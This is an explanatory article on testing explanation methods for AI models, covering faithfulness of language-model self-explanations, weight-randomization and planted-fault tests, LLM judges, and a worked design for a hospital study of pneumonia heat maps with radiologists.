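A weight-randomization test would reveal very little about a language model's self-explanations. The weights that determine the model's answers also let it write, so randomizing them makes it produce strings of unrelated tokens, and its explanation always changes. Every model would therefore pass, including one that invents its explanations. A useful test has to change the connection between the explanation and the decision without damaging the model's ability to write.

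Mayne and colleagues did this by replacing each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gain for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Its own explanations | Explanations by other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
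| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Every family did better with its own explanations, and the 95% confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Gemma 3 also had an advantage, although it does not write a separate chain of reasoning that it could have copied.

The advantage is small, though. Explanations by other models produced 88% to 95% of the gain, even though those models had no access to the one that the observers were predicting. Most of the improvement in prediction is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge. The models may reason in similar ways about heart disease or income, which could make one model's explanation partly right about another.

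It is easier to test whether an explanation depends on the model it describes when a language model explains a separate model, because researchers can change that model without damaging the one writing the explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. A language model with no access to a classifier wrote explanations of it, and an automated judge used them to predict which way the classifier's output would move when an input changed. These explanations scored 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and outscored those from every system that could examine the classifier. The language model and the judge could both rely on general knowledge, such as that high glucose suggests diabetes.

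Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. The score of the language model without access fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text. Their own system, FAX, breaks a draft explanation into claims and tests doubtful ones by changing an input and running the classifier. Its score went from 0.70 to 0.71. Kim and colleagues treat the comparison only as a diagnostic because retraining changes more than the removed feature's influence. Unlike randomization, however, retraining leaves a working model to explain.

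They also trained three agents to play Crafter, a survival game, with different goals: finding diamonds, collecting many items, and not attacking monsters. Two agents may take the same action for different reasons, so knowing the game is not enough to explain a particular agent. In Crafter, the language model without access scored 0.14 for faithfulness and 0.99 for fluency, while FAX scored 0.46 and 0.97. The judge tested explanations by editing the game state and running the agent. FAX checks its own claims in much the same way, so the test may have favored it.

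Researchers could test self-explanations in a similar way by training copies of one language model to follow different known rules, then checking whether each copy's explanation describes its own rule.

### Programs in place of people

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed SimEvals, a method for choosing explanations before running a study with people. They train a program on the information a participant would see, such as an input and its explanation, and measure how well it performs the participant's task on new cases. On three tasks, including forward simulation, the programs identified explanations that also helped people.

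If a program succeeds, the explanation contains useful information, but people may not be able to extract it. The program can learn from thousands of examples and use patterns too faint for people to see in a noisy map. SimEvals are therefore better for ruling out explanations that contain nothing useful than for predicting how much the others will help people.

A language model can read explanations as a person would, without such training. Chen, Zhong and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 and GPT-4 drew the same conclusions from explanations as people did. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

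| Pair of judges | Factual questions | Choosing the better reply |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| A person and GPT-3 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, so it was a reasonable substitute for another annotator on the factual questions. People agreed so little on which reply was better that matching their choices is weak evidence that a judge is right. The annotators had passed an exam and followed strict rules about what an explanation implies, so their agreement with GPT-4 doesn't show how an ordinary user would read the explanation.

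The high score for explanations written without access to the classifier shows that a judge's own knowledge is another problem. Mayne and colleagues compared predictions with and without the explanation, which removes the credit for answers the judge could already predict. But this comparison doesn't account for differences between the judge's knowledge and a person's. Someone who knows little about heart disease might learn more from an explanation than a language model does, or might fail to follow it.

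The choice of judge also affects the scores. Mayne and colleagues averaged over five observers to avoid relying too heavily on any one, and noticed that small open models were more likely to change their prediction when the question changed. When Kim and colleagues used a smaller judge, the faithfulness scores fell, but FAX still came first. Rankings may therefore be more reliable than scores, although both judges in that comparison came from the same Qwen3 family as the model that wrote the explanations.

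Neither team asked people to make the predictions, and Kim and colleagues state that a study with people is needed to confirm that the gains improve human understanding. Mayne and colleagues measured an improvement of 3.8 to 10.8 points in how well language models predict one another. When Hase and Bansal gave students a similar test with changed inputs, they found no firm evidence that explanations helped.

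## Designing one evaluation that answers both questions

Someone deciding whether to use an explanation method can start with the test that takes the least effort, work up from there, and stop if the method fails one. A weight test requires no new model or participants. A test with a planted fault requires training another model, and a study with the intended users can take months. Suppose a hospital has a classifier for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays and wants to know whether to show radiologists a heat map with each output.

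### State the claim

The hospital should begin by writing down what the heat maps are supposed to do, because each claim needs a different test.

| Claim | Test that could refute it |
|---|---|
| The map depends on what the model learned | Compare it with maps from copies of the model with random weights |
| The map reveals a fault | Plant the fault in one model and compare its maps with a sound model's |
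| The map helps people predict the model | Hide the maps and ask people to predict outputs for new images |
| The map improves reliance | Score people's decisions on right and wrong outputs separately |

An engineer whose monitoring program will read the maps may need only the first two claims. The hospital needs the last claim, since it wants radiologists to catch the classifier's mistakes. It also needs the first if it plans to tell them the map explains the classifier.

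The hospital should also decide how large a gain would justify the time radiologists spend looking at maps. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends registering the study online beforehand, which makes it harder for researchers to pick a favorable measure after seeing the results. It also recommends checking the measures with a small pilot study and interviews with experts.

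### Run the weight test with baselines

The hospital makes several copies of the classifier with random weights and compares their maps with the trained model's. To measure how much the maps vary for other reasons, it also compares the random copies' maps with each other, and the trained model's maps before and after a tiny change to each X-ray.

Suppose the trained and random maps have an average correlation of 0.2. If the trained maps from before and after the tiny change have a correlation of 0.9, randomizing the weights had a much larger effect than noise. If the before-and-after correlation is only 0.25, noise could explain nearly all of the apparent sensitivity to the weights.

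The similarity measure should suit whoever will use the maps. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) compared gradient maps for pictures of clothing from two models, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The maps had a rank correlation of about 0.001 but an SSIM of 0.70. A program that uses the ranking could easily tell these maps apart, but a person looking at them might not.

Even a clear pass doesn't show that the highlighted pixels matter to the classifier, so the hospital should add a deletion test. Lucatelli and colleagues ran one on their weather model by replacing inputs with average values and measuring how far the forecast moved. Replacing the inputs that Integrated Gradients ranked highest moved the forecast more than replacing inputs in random order or in order of size. The researchers left one input unchanged throughout because the model copies it directly to its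 output, so any method that ranked it first would have looked faithful.

### Plant a fault

The planted fault should resemble one that the hospital is worried about, such as a classifier that relies on a tag printed on the X-ray. Even if the maps reveal this fault, that wouldn't show that they can reveal mislabeled training images. The hospital also needs to test the maps on a sound model to see how often they raise false alarms.

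*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two ways that Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests with people. In the first, people see a faulty model's predictions and explanations, then say what is wrong with its reasoning and whether they trust it. A control group sees only the predictions. In the second, people choose between two models that perform about equally well. If one performed noticeably worse, people could identify the faulty model by its mistakes.

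A small test of this kind can make a larger study unnecessary. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, tested saliency maps on classifiers trained on photographs with captions printed on them. Fifty people saw Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad maps and judged whether the caption or the rest of the image mattered more to the classifier. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. A hospital that got this result should change the display or the method before asking radiologists to take part in a larger study.

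### Compare three groups of users

If the maps pass these tests, the hospital can run a study with radiologists. Everyone sees the same X-rays with the trained classifier's outputs and confidence scores, and judges whether each output is right. Half of the outputs are wrong, so accepting them all would give a score of 50%. The hospital assigns each radiologist at random to one of three groups:

- The first group sees no heat maps.
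- The second group sees heat maps from copies of the classifier with random weights.
- The third group sees heat maps from the trained classifier.

The random copy's map should explain the class that the trained classifier chose, and both kinds of map should use the same colors and scaling. Every group must see the trained classifier's outputs because people can reject a randomized model just because its labels are wrong, as they did in Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 study. The radiologists should not know which maps they have until the study ends, and the X-rays should come from past cases so that a misleading map can't harm a patient.

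Colin and colleagues used control maps from a program unrelated to the classifier. Maps from a random copy are a closer comparison because they come from the same explanation method and architecture. But if the method fails the weight test, the second and third groups will see nearly the same maps. The hospital could then drop the second group and test only whether having a map helps.

Suppose the three groups are right 60%, 64% and 72% of the time. The total gain from the trained classifier's maps is

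$$72 - 60 = (64 - 60) + (72 - 64) = 4 + 8$$

Having a picture accounts for four of the 12 points, and what the trained weights add accounts for the other eight. Without the second group, the hospital would have attributed all 12 points to information about what the classifier learned.

The split is only approximate, because random maps may mislead people. Suppose the maps draw attention to the wrong part of the X-ray and lower accuracy by three points. A harmless picture would then raise accuracy by seven points instead of four, and the trained weights would add only five. Random maps may also help in ways unrelated to the classifier, such as by outlining the lungs.

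The trained classifier's maps may also leak the answer. If they are faint whenever the classifier is unsure, radiologists could learn to reject outputs with faint maps without learning which parts of the image the classifier uses. Showing everyone the confidence score reduces this problem. A study where people predict the outputs can prevent leaks by hiding the maps during the test. Lai and Tan (2018) took a related precaution in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They highlighted words in hotel reviews but did not show whether each word counted for or against the review being genuine, because that would have revealed the model's prediction.

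### Studies with similar control groups

A brief search of preprints found no study that paired maps from a weight-randomized copy with the trained model's outputs, although one may exist in a medical or psychology journal. Most studies covered by *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) compared explanations with no explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) calls that comparison flawed because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will raise satisfaction. Some researchers use random or uninformative explanations as a baseline because, according to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), even a meaningless number can lead both experts and novices to trust a model too much.

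The closest match is an experiment in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), which asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most groups saw predictions from the same model, and some also saw one of three kinds of map. The real maps came from applying Integrated Gradients to that model. The "spurious" maps came from a second model, trained on photographs whose backgrounds had been brightened or darkened according to the person's age. The random maps highlighted areas near the edge of the photograph, whatever it showed.

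| Shown with the photograph | Average error, in years | How reasonable the maps seemed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | |
| Prediction | 8.4 | |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The errors with the three maps are in the expected order, but the differences are not statistically significant. Judging by the confidence intervals, the real maps' advantage over the random ones could be anything from about zero to 1.4 years. Faulty maps didn't significantly reduce people's agreement with the model either. One participant noticed that the maps were poor at locating the face but accepted the predictions because the ages sounded mostly right.

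The random maps in Chu and colleagues' experiment were unrelated to the photograph. Maps from a copy of the model with randomized weights would still follow the photograph's edges, so they might look more convincing. The experiment may therefore underestimate how readily people would accept maps from such a copy.

Lai and Tan made a similar comparison with text. When they showed people a model's prediction about a hotel review, highlighting random words increased trust in the prediction, though highlighting the words that influenced the prediction increased trust more.

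*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models instead of people to judge forecasts of a household's energy use. The judges were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 45.8% with a mismatched one and 47.9% with the real one. This gives a difference of 0.8 points for having a text and 2.1 for its content, but none of the differences between conditions is significant. The explanations raised the judges' confidence, and the comparison with mismatched texts showed that this increase came from having a text rather than from its content.

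### Work out how many people to recruit

For a comparison of two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the standardized effect, the expected difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. With this many people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If individual scores in the hospital's study have a standard deviation of 20 points, the three comparisons need very different numbers of people.

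| Comparison | Difference in points | Standardized effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map and random copy's map | 4 | 0.2 | 400 |
| Random copy's map and trained model's map | 8 | 0.4 | 100 |
| No map and trained model's map | 12 | 0.6 | 45 |

With 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for each difference extends about 5.5 points either way. The hospital could conclude that the trained weights help, since the interval for that gain runs from 2.5 to 13.5 points. It couldn't tell whether having a picture helps, because that interval runs from −1.5 to 9.5. To test both gains and correct for making two comparisons, it would need to replace the 16 in the formula with about 19, which gives 119 people per group for an effect of 0.4.

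By the same formula, with groups of about 30 people, Colin and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.73. Lai and Tan, with groups of 80, had the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.45. Either study could easily have missed smaller benefits. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one scenario at only $50, so they could have afforded larger groups of online workers.

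A pilot study without explanations helps the hospital estimate the standard deviation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends such a pilot for another reason, to find out what people don't already know and choose explanations that supply it. A map can't help much if radiologists already spot 95% of the mistakes.

Longer tests reduce the number of people needed because luck affects each score less. Suppose the radiologists' underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points. Detecting an 8-point gain then takes about 105 people per group with a 10-question test and about 70 with a 40-question test.

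However, extra answers from the same people can add less information than answers from new people. Chu and colleagues calculated that they needed 546 guesses per group to detect a difference of one year, and they collected about 828 from about 83 people. But people who guess too high on one photograph may do so on others. If the same person's errors had a correlation of even 0.1, the 828 guesses would contain about as much information as 436 independent ones, fewer than the 546 needed.

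Recruiting three hundred radiologists may be impossible, but a study needs far fewer people if each participant completes every condition. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports a preregistered study with this design, in which 85 clinical participants judged whether a model's advice about chest X-rays was correct. Each participant saw 20 cases in each of four conditions, in random order. If participants' scores in two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, testing about 50 people in both conditions measures the difference as precisely as testing two separate groups of 100.

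But a radiologist who learns from the maps that the classifier relies on a printed tag will still know this after the maps are removed. Repeated conditions are therefore better for testing whether a map helps while it is on the screen than for testing what people learn about a model.

### Interpret the four outcomes

In the table, "helps" means that people did better with the trained model's maps than without maps.

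| Weight test | People | Conclusion | Rival explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Helps | The maps depend on the learned weights and help these people with this task | The gain comes from having a picture, or the maps leak the answer | Compare with maps from random copies, and hide the maps during a prediction test |
| Passes | No clear help | The maps depend on the learned weights, but people have not shown that they can use them | The maps are noisy or hard to read, the training was too short, or the study was too small | Improve the display and training, then repeat with more people |
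| Fails | Helps | The maps help with the task, but the gain is not evidence that they explain what the model learned | The maps direct attention to the object, or the similarity measure missed a difference that people can see | Compare with an edge drawing, and repeat the weight test with another measure |
| Fails | No clear help | The hospital has no reason to use the maps for this task | The images make even good maps look alike, or the study was too small | Try another method, or test this one on images where only a known part determines the label |

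If the maps pass but don't help, the classifier may be the problem. Radiologists may ignore a map that highlights the edge of the X-ray even if the classifier relies on that edge. The planted fault helps here because the researchers know what a correct map of the faulty model should highlight.

A result of "no clear help" also doesn't show that the explanation has no effect. If the smallest worthwhile gain is five points and the confidence interval runs from −2 to 9, the gain may or may not be worthwhile. The hospital can rule out a worthwhile gain only if the whole interval lies below five. Lukassen and colleagues similarly defined a range of effects too small to matter, and required 95% of the estimated probability to lie inside it before accepting that an explanation made no practical difference. When they compared judges who had the forecast explanation, importance scores and accuracy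 figures with judges who had none of these, only 35% of the probability lay inside the range, so a small benefit was still possible.

### What to report

A published report should give readers enough detail to repeat the tests and to disagree with the conclusion. It should include the following:

- The claim, the intended users and the smallest worthwhile gain, with a note of whether the researchers set these before collecting data.
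- The model, its training data and every setting of the explanation method and display, including the baseline and whether the map shows signs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.
- The layers randomized, the number of random copies, the similarity measures, and the baseline results for noise and for pairs of random copies.
- The planted fault, how the researchers confirmed that the model relied on it, and how often the maps raised a false alarm on a sound model.
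- How the researchers recruited people, whom they excluded, what each group saw, and whether the maps were visible during the test.
- The share of outputs that were wrong, and each group's accuracy on right and wrong outputs separately, not just a Utility score.
- A confidence interval for every comparison, including those that showed no benefit.

For the invented study, the hospital could report that half of the classifier's outputs were wrong, and that radiologists correctly judged 72% of all outputs with the classifier's heat maps, 64% with maps from randomized copies and 60% without maps. It could also report a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 13.5 points for the 8-point gain over the randomized copies. Another hospital could then repeat the study with its own radiologists, which it couldn't do if the first hospital reported only that heat maps make the classifier interpretable.
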